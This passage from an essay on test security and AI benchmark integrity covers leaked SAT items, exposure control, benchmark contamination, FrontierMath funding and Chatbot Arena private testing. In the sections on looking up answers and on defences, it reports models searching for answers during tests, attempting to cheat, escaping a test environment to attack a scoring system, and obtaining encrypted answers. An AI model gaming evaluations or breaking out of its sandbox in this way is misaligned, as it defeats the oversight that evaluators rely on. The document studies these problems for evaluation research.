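The letter also says that the College Board replaces a form if it learns of a leak early enough. If it learns late and the leak seems contained, it may give the test anyway and check the scores for signs of cheating afterwards. If the leak is wide, it cancels the sitting, as it did in China and Macau in January 2016. Later that year hundreds of questions from future exams leaked, and the College Board withdrew the affected forms, according to THE Journal's *Massive Breach Exposes Hundreds of Questions for Future SAT Exams* (2016). In 2017 it reduced the number of international test dates but kept reusing American forms abroad, according to Chang's *College Board Tightens SAT Security But Continues Using Old U.S. Tests Overseas* (2017). Reuse caused another dispute in 2018, when more than 2,100 people signed a petition to cancel the American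 scores from that August's SAT, according to Education Week.

Nobody knows how much these leaks inflated scores overall. Ding's result is one student's account, and a College Board vice president told Reuters that the organisation had no figures on how many test-takers had seen real questions in advance.

### How publishers limit the damage

Publishers can make leaks less harmful by building a large bank of items. Suppose a bank has 1,000 items and each sitting draws 100 at random. Any given item has a 90 per cent chance of staying out of a sitting, so the share of the bank that someone has seen after ten sittings is

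1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Now suppose that everyone shares what they saw and a new candidate memorises all of it. This candidate's true score, the one they would get on unseen items, is 60 per cent. They answer every seen item correctly and 60 per cent of the others:

0.65 + (0.35 × 0.60) ≈ 0.86

The table shows the result for weaker and stronger candidates, and for a bank ten times as large.

| True score | Score after ten sittings, 1,000 items | Score after ten sittings, 10,000 items |
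|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 37% |
| 60% | 86% | 64% |
| 90% | 97% | 91% |

Weak candidates gain the most. With the smaller bank, the gap between the weakest and strongest candidates in the table shrinks from 60 points to 21, so the test also becomes worse at telling them apart. Elon University's archive of predictions includes a 1994 proposal by Katzman, the founder of Kaplan's rival the Princeton Review, for a bank of 10,000 items, including thousands of old, published questions. He thought this would make it impossible for candidates to memorise and share a significant number of answers.

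An adaptive test does not draw items at random. The computer looks for the item that will reveal most about a candidate of that level, so it uses a few excellent items constantly and others hardly at all. The Sympson-Hetter method, which dates from 1985, limits this. The publisher sets a maximum exposure rate, for example 20 per cent of candidates, and simulates thousands of tests to find out how often the computer would select each item. If it would select an item for 80 per cent of candidates, the publisher programs it to show the item on only a quarter of those occasions, because 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. In general, the probability of showing a selected item is

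K = r / P(S), or 1 if P(S) is no greater than r

where r is the maximum exposure rate and P(S) is the share of candidates for whom the computer selects the item. When it skips an item, the computer takes its next choice, which makes other items more common. The publisher therefore repeats the simulation until every item stays within the limit. The test becomes slightly less precise, because candidates no longer always get the most informative item. And if 100,000 people take the test, a 20 per cent limit still lets 20,000 of them see the item. FairTest quotes an ETS designer who acknowledged that no such limit could stop an organised group.

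Publishers also retire items after a certain amount of use or after a leak. Replacing them creates a new form of the test, and no two forms are equally difficult. Equating adjusts scores for the difference. In a common design, the two forms share some questions, called anchor items. Suppose one group averages 60 per cent on the anchor items and 65 per cent on the rest of the old form, while another group averages 60 per cent on both the anchor items and the rest of the new form. The groups seem equally able, so the new form is probably about 5 points harder, and the publisher raises scores on it to compensate.

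This goes wrong if the anchor items leak. Suppose the second group has memorised them and averages 80 per cent on them. That group then looks much more able than the first, so the new form looks much harder than it is. The publisher adjusts scores on the new form upward by too much, and even candidates who never saw a leaked question get inflated results. Anchor items are therefore worth stealing and risky to reuse, but this equating design depends on reusing them.

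After a test, publishers look for statistical signs of cheating. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (Hao and Fauss, 2024) lists methods that search for similar answers, unusual gains and odd response times. A candidate who answers very hard questions correctly in a few seconds may have seen them before. But false alarms are a serious problem when cheating is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates cheated. A method that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 800 cheats and 990 honest candidates.

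American courts have accepted such methods within limits. Toch (1983), in *Judge Upholds E.T.S. Policy in Case on Suspected Cheating*, reported that a New Jersey judge considered ETS's statistical checks fair. But New York's highest court later ruled that ETS had breached its contract with Brian Dalton, whose SAT score had risen by 410 points, by failing to consider his explanation that he had taken a preparation course (*Education Week*, *ETS Fails Court Test*, 1996).

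### How test items reach AI models

Test questions probably leak most often through the public web, which developers copy on a huge scale for training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that questions can enter training data from a benchmark's own files, or from blog posts and teaching materials that discuss them. Some developers may also add test questions deliberately.

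Leaks can lead a developer to abandon a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software, and a model solves one if its fix passes hidden automated tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of models' programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

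OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human programmer's repair, and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced specific details of some tasks. Gemini produced one repair word for word from a prompt that contained little more than the task's identification number.

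OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the hidden tests rejected repairs that worked. The tests for one task required a setting named "edit_only", which was not in the instructions. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and in its written reasoning it referred to the setting and to the software version that had introduced it. A good programmer who did not know about the setting could have written a working repair and still failed, so the faulty marking increased the advantage that contamination gave.

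OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added to each model's score. Its evidence casts doubt on small differences between the leading models, but it does not show that the models can't program. Secrecy probably could not have protected this benchmark, because the repairs were on public websites before anyone turned them into test items. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30 per cent of the new benchmark's tasks were broken.

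Questions can also leak during testing. When an evaluator tests a closed model, it sends every question to servers that the developer or its cloud provider runs. If the developer logs those prompts, it has a copy of the test. The American government's evaluator, CAISI, reported in 2025 that it had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a version of CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, that included private tasks. Private tasks like these leave an evaluator's control the first time it uses them, unless it can run the model on its own machines. This makes contamination possible, but it isn't evidence that either company trained on the tasks. The anonymous accounts that Artificial Analysis uses may hide the evaluator's identity, but the questions still reach the same servers.

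An evaluator can ask for a no-retention agreement, in which the developer promises to delete the prompts and answers after processing them and not to train on them. Outsiders can rarely check whether the developer keeps this promise. The developer may also have a good reason to want an exception, since many companies keep logs to detect misuse, and a misuse filter is likely to flag test questions about hacking or biological weapons.

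The people who write test items are another possible source of leaks. Developers hire programmers, doctors and mathematicians to write training tasks, and evaluators need the same kinds of people to write tests. A contractor could sell the same task to both, or write two similar tasks without meaning to. The medical-exam study from 2025 suggests that accidental similarity is most likely in narrow subjects, though this evidence is indirect because models wrote the questions. Contracts for training data are usually confidential, so outsiders have difficulty investigating such leaks.

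A sponsor may also receive a copy of the benchmark it pays for. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and received most of it, an arrangement that drew criticism in early 2025. Even if a sponsor never trains on its copy, it can test many versions of a model on it and release the one that scores best.

### Looking up answers during the test

Many models can now search the web while they work, so a test question can leak to them even if it was never in their training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested research agents on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on medical exams, their main agent found a page containing both the question and its answer. It answered about 98 per cent of those questions correctly, against 84 per cent of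 the questions for which its search had turned up only links to sites that host test material. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, the leaks added about 3 points to the overall score. Wang and colleagues put the largest effect in any of their benchmarks at 4 per cent.

Other tests have shown smaller effects. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's past test records for agents that had looked up solutions. They found successful cases in 0.3 per cent of the records for the hacking benchmark Cybench and 0.1 per cent of those for SWE-bench Verified. These figures are lower bounds, because the search could have missed cases. All the Cybench cases involved OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, the newer and more capable of the models tested, so the problem may grow as models improve. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked for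 cheating had attempted it, though it counted any action outside the rules of the task as cheating, not only looking up answers.

Evaluators can block this route more easily than most others. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version of the test that runs without network access. Epoch AI also deletes each software project's later history, which contains the human-written fix. Neither measure helps if the model learned the fix in training. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

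Isolation can also fail against capable models. In July 2026, according to Angulo and colleagues, models that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke out of their test environment and into another organisation's systems. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings. It first said that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that they had attacked the scoring system.

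### Which defences work for models

A large item bank protects a test from human candidates partly because they forget most of what they see, but a developer's logs can keep every item. If an evaluator sends all 1,000 items to a developer in one test, the developer can have the whole bank at once. Drawing 100 items at random for each test reduces that to about 65 per cent after ten tests, but the evaluator would still need a much larger bank to test every new model for several years.

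In AI evaluation, exposure limits like the Sympson-Hetter method also need to count developers instead of test-takers. A limit of 20 per cent of candidates makes sense when each candidate sees an item separately, but a developer that has seen an item can train all its later models on it. The evaluator could reserve some items for each developer, which would confine any leak to that developer. Scores from different items would then need equating, but the evaluator could compare the items' difficulty by running an openly available model on all of them, on its own machines.

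Retiring test items after use also works well for AI evaluation. An item that leaks through a prompt log can't affect the training of the model that has just answered it, but it could affect the training of that developer's next model. The evaluator can therefore use the item once and then publish it or throw it away. The remaining obstacle is cost, as it was for the College Board, because experts take a long time to write difficult professional tasks.

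To keep published items out of training data, benchmark authors can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from memory, its training data probably included those files or something that quoted the string. But a canary string works only if developers look for it, and a question copied into a blog post no longer carries it. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canary strings and that authors put benchmarks behind passwords. Passwords may not be enough, though. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had obtained a public benchmark's encrypted answers during a test.

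Statistical detection is in some ways easier with models than with human test-takers, because an evaluator can question a model about an item for hours, read its reasoning and run it again from the start. Finding a memorised answer is strong evidence of contamination, but failing to find one proves little. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared several detection methods on models trained to reason at length. One method averaged 88 in one training set-up and 58 in another, on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing.

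Evaluators should therefore report what they did to prevent contamination as well as what they found. Angulo and colleagues propose a form that records this for every score, because a benchmark's author can't know what tools a model will have in a later test. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination, and they had two people check 41 documents, including developers' releases and evaluation papers. None of the documents covered all five kinds. The two checkers often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the detailed counts are rough.

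The College Board can also cancel a cheater's score and ban the cheater from future tests. A third-party evaluator has little such power over a developer. It can refuse to publish a contaminated score, but it would struggle to ban a developer, because it exists to test models from only a handful of companies.

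## Private test sets and trust in those who keep them

Test publishers and AI evaluators prevent many leaks by keeping their items secret. A private test set consists of items that the evaluator withholds from the public and from the developer. Outsiders who can't read the items can't find errors in the answer key, notice that the test neglects half of the subject, or tell whether one developer received a copy early, so anyone who relies on the test has to trust the people who keep it.

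### New York's truth-in-testing law

In 1979 New York State passed a "truth-in-testing" law that opened admissions tests to inspection. Walsh (1990), in *New York Test-Disclosure Law Illegal, Judge Rules*, reported that publishers had to give the state their tests and their studies of the tests' validity and fairness. Test-takers could get the questions, their own answers and the correct ones. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader noted in *Truth-in-Test Law Bodes and Ill Wind for SATs, ACTs* that publishers could still withhold the unscored questions they used to make scores comparable across versions of a test.

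Publishers objected mainly to the cost, because they could not reuse a test after disclosing it. In 1990 a College Board vice president said replacing each disclosed SAT form cost more than $300,000 (Walsh, 1990, *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law*). The College Board offered the SAT four times a year in New York and six times elsewhere. It had also announced that it would cancel nine of its 14 achievement tests in the state, according to JTA's *New York State Law to Benefit College Bound Jewish Students*. ETS added that it would not be able to equate scores from one year to the next.

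Nader replied that, according to ETS's own internal studies, only 5 per cent of a student's SAT fee went to preparing questions, while about 25 per cent went to the profit margin of ETS and its clients. Both sides may have been right about different tests. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) covered a single sitting with 300,000 candidates, enough to bring the cost of a $300,000 form down to about a dollar per candidate. If a Hebrew test with a thousand candidates cost as much to write, each would have to pay $300. AI evaluators are closer to the Hebrew test, since only a handful of developers take their tests.

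Toch's *E.T.S. Unveils 'Code of Fair Testing' Plans* (1981) reports that ETS complied and that the sponsors of its four main tests then extended disclosure nationwide. The owners of the medical school admissions test sued instead, arguing that they would run out of usable questions. A federal judge ruled in 1990 that the law conflicted with copyright, but Education Week reported in 1991 that an appeals court had set the ruling aside and ordered a trial. The state later settled on partial disclosure. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*, requires the College Board to disclose four SAT forms in a year with seven or more regular sittings, and the medical test's owners to file one form every four years.

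Outside readers found mistakes. FairTest's director told Walsh that there had been hundreds of challenges to ETS questions, of which about a dozen succeeded and four led ETS to rescore an exam. ETS's president counted four errors on the SAT and its practice version, the PSAT, between 1980 and 1985. He also said only about 6 per cent of SAT candidates paid the $10 fee to see their test booklet.

One PSAT question asked how many faces a solid would have if two pyramids were joined along a triangular face. ETS's answer was seven. A 17-year-old, Daniel Lowen, pointed out that in two places a face of one pyramid lies flush with a face of the other, which leaves five. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reported that ETS accepted this and changed almost 250,000 scores. In *Pyramid Power*, Wainer (1981) then analysed the answers of nearly 830,000 candidates and found that even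 detailed statistics would not have revealed the mistake. Lowen might have found it without the disclosure law. But a publisher that keeps its questions secret can't count on its own statistics to reveal a wrong answer key, so somebody still has to read the questions.

### Why a hidden test can reward breadth

Secrecy can also change what developers train their models to do. Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this in *Strategic Evaluation* as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that are good at everything society needs, but it knows only some of the relevant tasks. The developer wants a high score and may know of tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

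Suppose the developer can run two rounds of training, each in either programming or bookkeeping. The first round in either skill raises the model's score in that skill by 20 points, and a second round in the same skill adds another 10. If the evaluator publishes a fixed test of programming, the developer gains 30 points on it by using both rounds for programming and only 20 by splitting them. It therefore ignores bookkeeping, even if customers need it. Truong and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a fixed, published test omits some tasks, the developer's best choice is in some circumstances not the best one for society.

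Now suppose the evaluator keeps its tasks hidden and draws one at random, and the developer thinks programming and bookkeeping are equally likely. Two rounds of training in programming now have an expected gain of 15 points, because they add nothing if the task is bookkeeping. One round of each adds 20 points whichever task is drawn, so the developer trains for both.

This works even if the evaluator has no bookkeeping tasks, as long as the developer believes it might have some. The result is fragile, because a developer that knows its evaluator well can guess what the hidden set leaves out. A developer that paid for the test or helped design it can guess this even more easily.

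### How repeated use gives a hidden test away

A score on a single task depends too much on chance, so the evaluator has to use many tasks. In the model, the developer sees the tasks after each round and gradually learns which kinds the evaluator uses and which it never uses.

Truong and colleagues put an upper limit on the resulting loss:

Δₜ ≤ 4B·kt / (kt + |F|)

- Δₜ is the loss to society after t rounds of testing. It is the difference in average performance, with tasks weighted by their importance to society, between the best model the developer could have built and the one it did build.
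- k is the number of tasks in each round, so kt is the total number that the developer has seen.
- F is the set of all tasks that matter, including those the evaluator doesn't know about, and |F| is how many there are.
- B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task.

The theorem assumes that the developer knows of every task in F and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance. The formula gives those beliefs the weight of |F| observations. After kt real observations, new evidence makes up kt/(kt + |F|) of the total weight, so the developer's beliefs can have moved at most that far from the truth about what society needs. The factor 4B converts this error into a loss in performance.

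The limit soon becomes useless. No two models differ by more than B on any task, so their weighted averages can't differ by more than B either, and the loss can never exceed B. The formula therefore adds information only while it gives a result below B:

4kt / (kt + |F|) < 1, which means kt < |F|/3

The table shows this for 3,000 tasks scored from 0 to 100, with 50 tasks in each round.

| Rounds | Tasks seen | Upper limit on the loss |
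|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 points |
| 5 | 250 | 31 points |
| 10 | 500 | 57 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 100 points |
| 40 | 2,000 | 160 points, which is impossible |

After 20 rounds the developer has seen a third of the tasks, and the theorem no longer rules out any outcome. The formula describes a worst case, so the real loss could still be small, and an evaluator can't use the formula to determine when to retire a test.

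Truong and colleagues also simulated the game with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The evaluator knew only 90 of the tasks, and those 90 covered four of the eight underlying skills. The loss grew over time, and grew faster when each round used more tasks. When the evaluator kept adding tasks in the areas it had neglected, the loss peaked and then fell. New tasks with the old mix of subjects would not have had this effect, because the developer learns the mix as well as the individual items. The evaluator would need outside information, such as user complaints, to find its gaps.

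### Secrecy in a simulated market

A second study from the same Stanford group is less favourable to secrecy. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated six developers competing for 51 groups of users over 40 rounds. Language models played the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, while in others their decisions followed simple rules. The researchers compared each developer's score on 13 benchmarks with the satisfaction of the users whose needs those benchmarks most closely matched.

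When all the benchmarks went from public to private, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on 10 of the 13 and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened on those three in all ten runs with language models. With simple rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

In the simulation, a hidden test weights abilities slightly differently from its public description. Suppose a clinical test should give 65 per cent of its weight to knowledge and 35 per cent to reasoning. A model that scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning would then score 57 overall. If the hidden version weights the two equally, the score rises to 60, though the model is no more useful to a doctor. Developers in the simulation had invested heavily in reasoning, so hidden tests that gave reasoning extra weight inflated their scores. Extra weight on their weaker abilities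 lowered their scores and usually narrowed the gap between score and usefulness.

In the runs with simple rules, this change in scoring accounted for 93 to 96 per cent of the effect. On 11 of the 13 benchmarks, secrecy had no detectable effect on the developers' real abilities. The simulation therefore offers little support for the idea that hidden tests make developers train more broadly, but it can't refute the idea either, because Dave and colleagues wrote the rules by which developers respond. The simulation also calculates satisfaction without data from real users, and they present their results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. These hypotheses are worth testing because only the keeper of a private set can see whether its balance has drifted.

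### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the sponsor. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which it said had solved just over 25 per cent of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). On the same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper, but did not yet disclose that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

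One of Epoch AI's contractors objected in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email to prevent leaks. Many of them did not know that an AI company was paying for their work or would receive it.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money, or OpenAI's access to the data, until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several readers answered that OpenAI could still use them to compare experimental models and training methods.

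Epoch AI then published the main terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI admitted that it had not systematically told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, although the contract had allowed it to.

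Epoch AI was also finalising a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he personally believed OpenAI's result, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout. Testing on only 50 problems is a weak check. If a model scores 25 per cent on the other 250 problems and has the same true ability on the holdout, its holdout score has a standard error of about 6 points. A difference of less than about 13 points between the two sets could easily be due to chance. OpenAI would also receive the holdout questions and could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them.

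Epoch AI now discloses the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark wherever it presents the scores. But secrecy had also hidden errors in the problems. In May 2026, when the benchmark had been in use for a year and a half, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, so few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have noticed the errors.

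Epoch AI has changed its terms for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a newer collection of problems that nobody has yet solved. Developers can pay to use the programs that check a proposed solution, and Epoch AI promises to offer all developers the same terms and never grant exclusive access. There is no list of answers to leak, but the fees still come from the companies whose models Epoch AI tests.

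### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that the company Arena now runs, has no answer key either, because it relies on users' votes. The dispute was over how many models a developer could test in private before choosing which one to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers tested many versions of their models and disclosed only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

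A developer gains from this even if all its versions are equally good. Each score contains some random error, since it depends on which users happened to vote. The chance that any one version scores more than two standard deviations too high is about 2.3 per cent. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is

1 − 0.977²⁷ ≈ 0.46

The average error of the luckiest version is almost exactly two standard deviations. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 rating points, the developer can expect to publish a score about 10 points too high. The advantage grows slowly with more attempts, from about 1.5 standard deviations for ten versions to about 2.5 for a hundred.

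Arena disputed much of the paper. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to all developers, and that the tests help them find the version people like best. It also argued that any boost from lucky scores is small and fades as new votes come in after release.

The size of the boost depends on how much the versions differ in true quality. If true quality varies as much as the measurement error does, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real, and Arena is right that testing has helped the developer find a better model. New votes reduce the boost in proportion to their share of the total. If the chosen version has 3,000 votes from before its selection and gets another 9,000 afterwards, a score based on all of them keeps a quarter of the original error, while a score based only on the new votes keeps none of it.

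Fresh votes don't help if the leaderboard ranks a different model from the one customers get. Meta's high-ranking entry in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower. Arena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a specially tuned version.

Arena now sells private testing as a service. If its income grows with the number of versions that developers submit, it has a reason not to limit that number. Dave and colleagues added paid submissions and best-of-several reporting to their simulation. In that small comparison, the effect on market concentration reversed depending on whether language models or simple rules ran the companies, so the results don't establish whether these practices raise or lower concentration.

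### How outsiders could check a secret test

Evaluators could keep items secret while they are in use and publish them later, as New York required. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system that would retire a fixed share of its questions every round and release them for inspection. If it retired a quarter per round, outsiders could read every question within four rounds. They would find errors too late to affect the first decisions based on a score, but the evaluator could still correct the score.

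Delayed release costs an evaluator more per test-taker than it cost the College Board. It also speeds up the learning that Truong and colleagues describe, because developers can study the retired questions to predict what the next ones will be like. It is unsuitable for some safety tests, since a detailed question about making a biological weapon may be dangerous to publish at any time.

For such tests, an evaluator could show the items to a few vetted researchers under a confidentiality agreement. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing each item's content, the models' answers and the scores whenever law and ethics permit. Its authors have built a public archive of more than 10.7 million answers to over 160,000 items. Vetted access would give up some of that openness to protect the test. The researchers would need to see the questions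 themselves because, as with the PSAT pyramids, a wrong answer key may not show up in score statistics alone.

A small audit can be enough to uncover a large problem. If 42 per cent of a benchmark's problems are faulty, the chance that ten problems chosen at random are all sound is

0.58¹⁰ ≈ 0.004

An outside mathematician who carefully checked ten FrontierMath problems would therefore almost certainly have found a faulty one. The check would have taken days to several weeks, since a typical problem takes a researcher hours and the hardest take days. That is little work for a benchmark that developers use to advertise their models.

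Commitments made in advance guard against the keeper or the developer changing something after seeing the results. Before a test, the evaluator can publish a hash of the file containing its items. A hash is a short string computed from the file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. When the evaluator later releases the file or shows it to an auditor, anyone who has it can recompute the hash and confirm that the items are the same. A matching hash does not show that the questions are good or that nobody saw them early.

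Applying the same principle would remove most of the advantage of private testing on Arena. Before seeing any scores, a developer could name the version it intends to release. Alternatively, it could agree that the leaderboard will list every version it tests. Arena could also restart the vote count once the developer has chosen which version to release. All three are easy to implement, but the first two take away part of what developers are paying for.

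Having several keepers can limit the damage any one of them can do, if they hold different items. Suppose each organisation has a 5 per cent chance of leaking its test in a given year. If five of them hold copies of one set, the chance that it leaks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If each writes its own set for the same domain, the chance of at least one leak is the same, but a leak exposes only a fifth of the items, and the other four sets serve as audit tests. A developer that has paid for early access to one set would stand out if its model did much worse on the others.

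Wohnig and colleagues propose spreading the work across a larger network of validators, who write and review each other's questions and gain or lose influence based on their track record. They have built a prototype but offer no evidence yet that such a network resists collusion. Separate keepers are a safeguard only if they are independent of each other, and today's evaluators share a small group of funders and clients. Some of the companies that keep private tests also sell training data to the developers they rank.

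## Does choosing and paying one's own examiner make the test easier?

An evaluator can favour a developer without showing it any test items. It might spend two weeks looking for a dangerous ability when six would have been reasonable, give the model too few tools, or call a worrying result inconclusive. Leniency here means any choice that makes a finding more favourable to the developer than the evidence supports.

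The case against developer-pays arrangements is an argument in four steps:

1. Evaluators want repeat business.
2. Developers prefer favourable findings, and are more likely to rehire an evaluator that supplies them.
3. Outsiders seldom notice leniency.
4. Findings therefore drift towards leniency.

Evaluations can become more lenient without any evaluator being dishonest. Suppose ten evaluators differ slightly in strictness, and developers tend to rehire the more lenient ones. The average report then becomes more lenient, even though no evaluator has changed its standards.

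### How well the argument fits AI evaluation

The need for repeat business is clearest at evaluators that charge developers, such as Apollo Research and Artificial Analysis, though METR also benefits from free tokens that developers provide.

The result a developer wants depends on the purpose of the test. Before a release, it wants private testers to find faults while they are still easy to fix. In a public ranking, it wants a high score. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming safety assessments can also suit developers, who are usually assumed to want mild ones, because a report that a model can scheme or break into computers also advertises how capable it is. The press gives such findings more attention than careful estimates of how often a model misbehaves. Leicht offers no measurements, but if the argument is right, evaluators may feel pressure to exaggerate some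 dangers as well as to play down others.

Outsiders can notice leniency more easily when the test involves less judgement. If a program scores a model on forty hacking exercises, anyone with the exercises and access to the model can repeat the test. A report that the evaluator found no sign of a dangerous ability is much harder to check, because the result depends on how hard the evaluator looked. If someone else gets the model to show the ability a year later, the evaluator can reply that the technique they used is new.

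An evaluator's reputation may be its main asset, which gives it a reason to be strict. Developers pay for a report because customers and regulators believe it, and a report from an evaluator known to be lenient is worth little. But this incentive works only if readers can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones, because otherwise a lenient evaluator keeps its reputation.

Another possible objection is that developers need somebody to find real faults. A model that deletes customers' files costs its developer money, so the developer has good reason to want strict tests for that fault. It has less reason to want strict tests for harms that fall mainly on other people, such as an epidemic that began with a model's advice. A developer can also hire strict testers for its private use and a lenient evaluator for the report it publishes.

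### How likely exposure has to be

A simple calculation shows when reputation is enough to keep an evaluator honest. The figures are invented. Suppose an evaluator has five clients, each worth $10 million in future profit margin, and a client leaves after a harsh report with probability 0.3. A harsh report then has an expected cost of

0.3 × $10 million = $3 million

Suppose also that if anyone exposes a lenient report, all five clients leave, at a cost of $50 million. If p is the chance of exposure, honesty pays when

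p × $50 million > $3 million, which means p > 6%

If the evaluator has only one client, exposure costs it just $10 million, and honesty pays only when p is above 30 per cent.

The value of a client cancels out of the calculation. What matters is the client's share of the evaluator's future income:

p > (probability that the client leaves) × (client's share of income)

A client that supplies half of the income therefore raises the threshold to 15 per cent, no matter how many small clients supply the rest. The table also shows a milder case, in which an evaluator that is exposed loses only half of its future income.

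| Client's share of income | Threshold if exposure costs everything | Threshold if exposure costs half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (one of twenty equal clients) | 1.5% | 3% |
| 14% (one of seven) | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| 20% (one of five) | 6% | 12% |
| 50% | 15% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% |

These thresholds apply to a favour for one client. If all five clients have models that deserve a harsh report and the evaluator uses the same gentle method on all of them, it avoids expected losses of $15 million, while exposure still costs $50 million. Honesty then pays only if the chance of exposure is above 30 per cent, the same threshold as for an evaluator with a single client. Having many clients therefore protects well against favouritism but poorly against a method that is too gentle for everybody.

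Nobody knows these probabilities for AI evaluators. The calculation also leaves out the new clients that a reputation for strictness might attract, and the fact that a lenient examiner may not be caught until years after being paid. Still, it suggests looking at how easily clients in other markets can leave and how often someone catches a lenient examiner there.

### England's competing exam boards

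In England, several exam boards offer the GCSE exams that pupils take at 16 and the A-levels they take at 18. Each school chooses a board for each subject and pays its fees, and league tables compare schools by their exam results. A school is thus in much the same position as an AI developer, because it selects and pays the organisation that examines its work.

In 2011 the Daily Telegraph sent undercover reporters to 13 seminars that four of the boards ran for teachers. Some teachers paid up to £200 to attend, according to BBC News' *Government calls for 'fundamental reform' of exam system*. One history examiner told teachers which topics to expect and added, "We're cheating, we're telling you the cycle." A chief examiner for the board Edexcel recommended its geography exam because "you don't have to teach a lot", according to HuffPost's *Exam Board Edexcel Insists Its Exams Are Just As Difficult*.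 Edexcel reviewed the matter itself and said it found no evidence that its exam was easier than its rivals'.

The regulator, Ofqual, obtained 52 hours of recordings. Its *Awarding Organisation Seminars for Teachers* (2011) reports that most of the material it had reviewed by then showed no unacceptable practice. But the boards suspended three examiners, and Ofqual ordered one board, WJEC, to withdraw a computing paper that about 450 candidates were due to take. The Telegraph had picked its seminars based on tips, so they were not a fair sample of the nearly 4,000 training events that boards ran that year.

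Ofqual had been spot-checking seminars before the Telegraph's investigation and had found them "well run, in our presence, but that is not surprising". If examiners behave well whenever they know the regulator is present, open inspection does little to raise their chance of being caught.

After taking evidence for nearly a year, the House of Commons Education Committee argued in July 2012 that exam boards have an obvious incentive to offer less demanding syllabuses, because schools need ever better grades and boards judge themselves by market share. FE Week noted that the Committee gave no specific examples, and BBC News' *Exams need 'fundamental reform', MPs say* observed that the report had "little tangible evidence" of a race to the bottom. The Committee did point to sharp shifts in market share when syllabuses changed. According to Tes' *The exam system is in crisis, MPs are told*, it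 also heard from Martin Collier, a former principal examiner in history, who blamed competition between boards for grade inflation.

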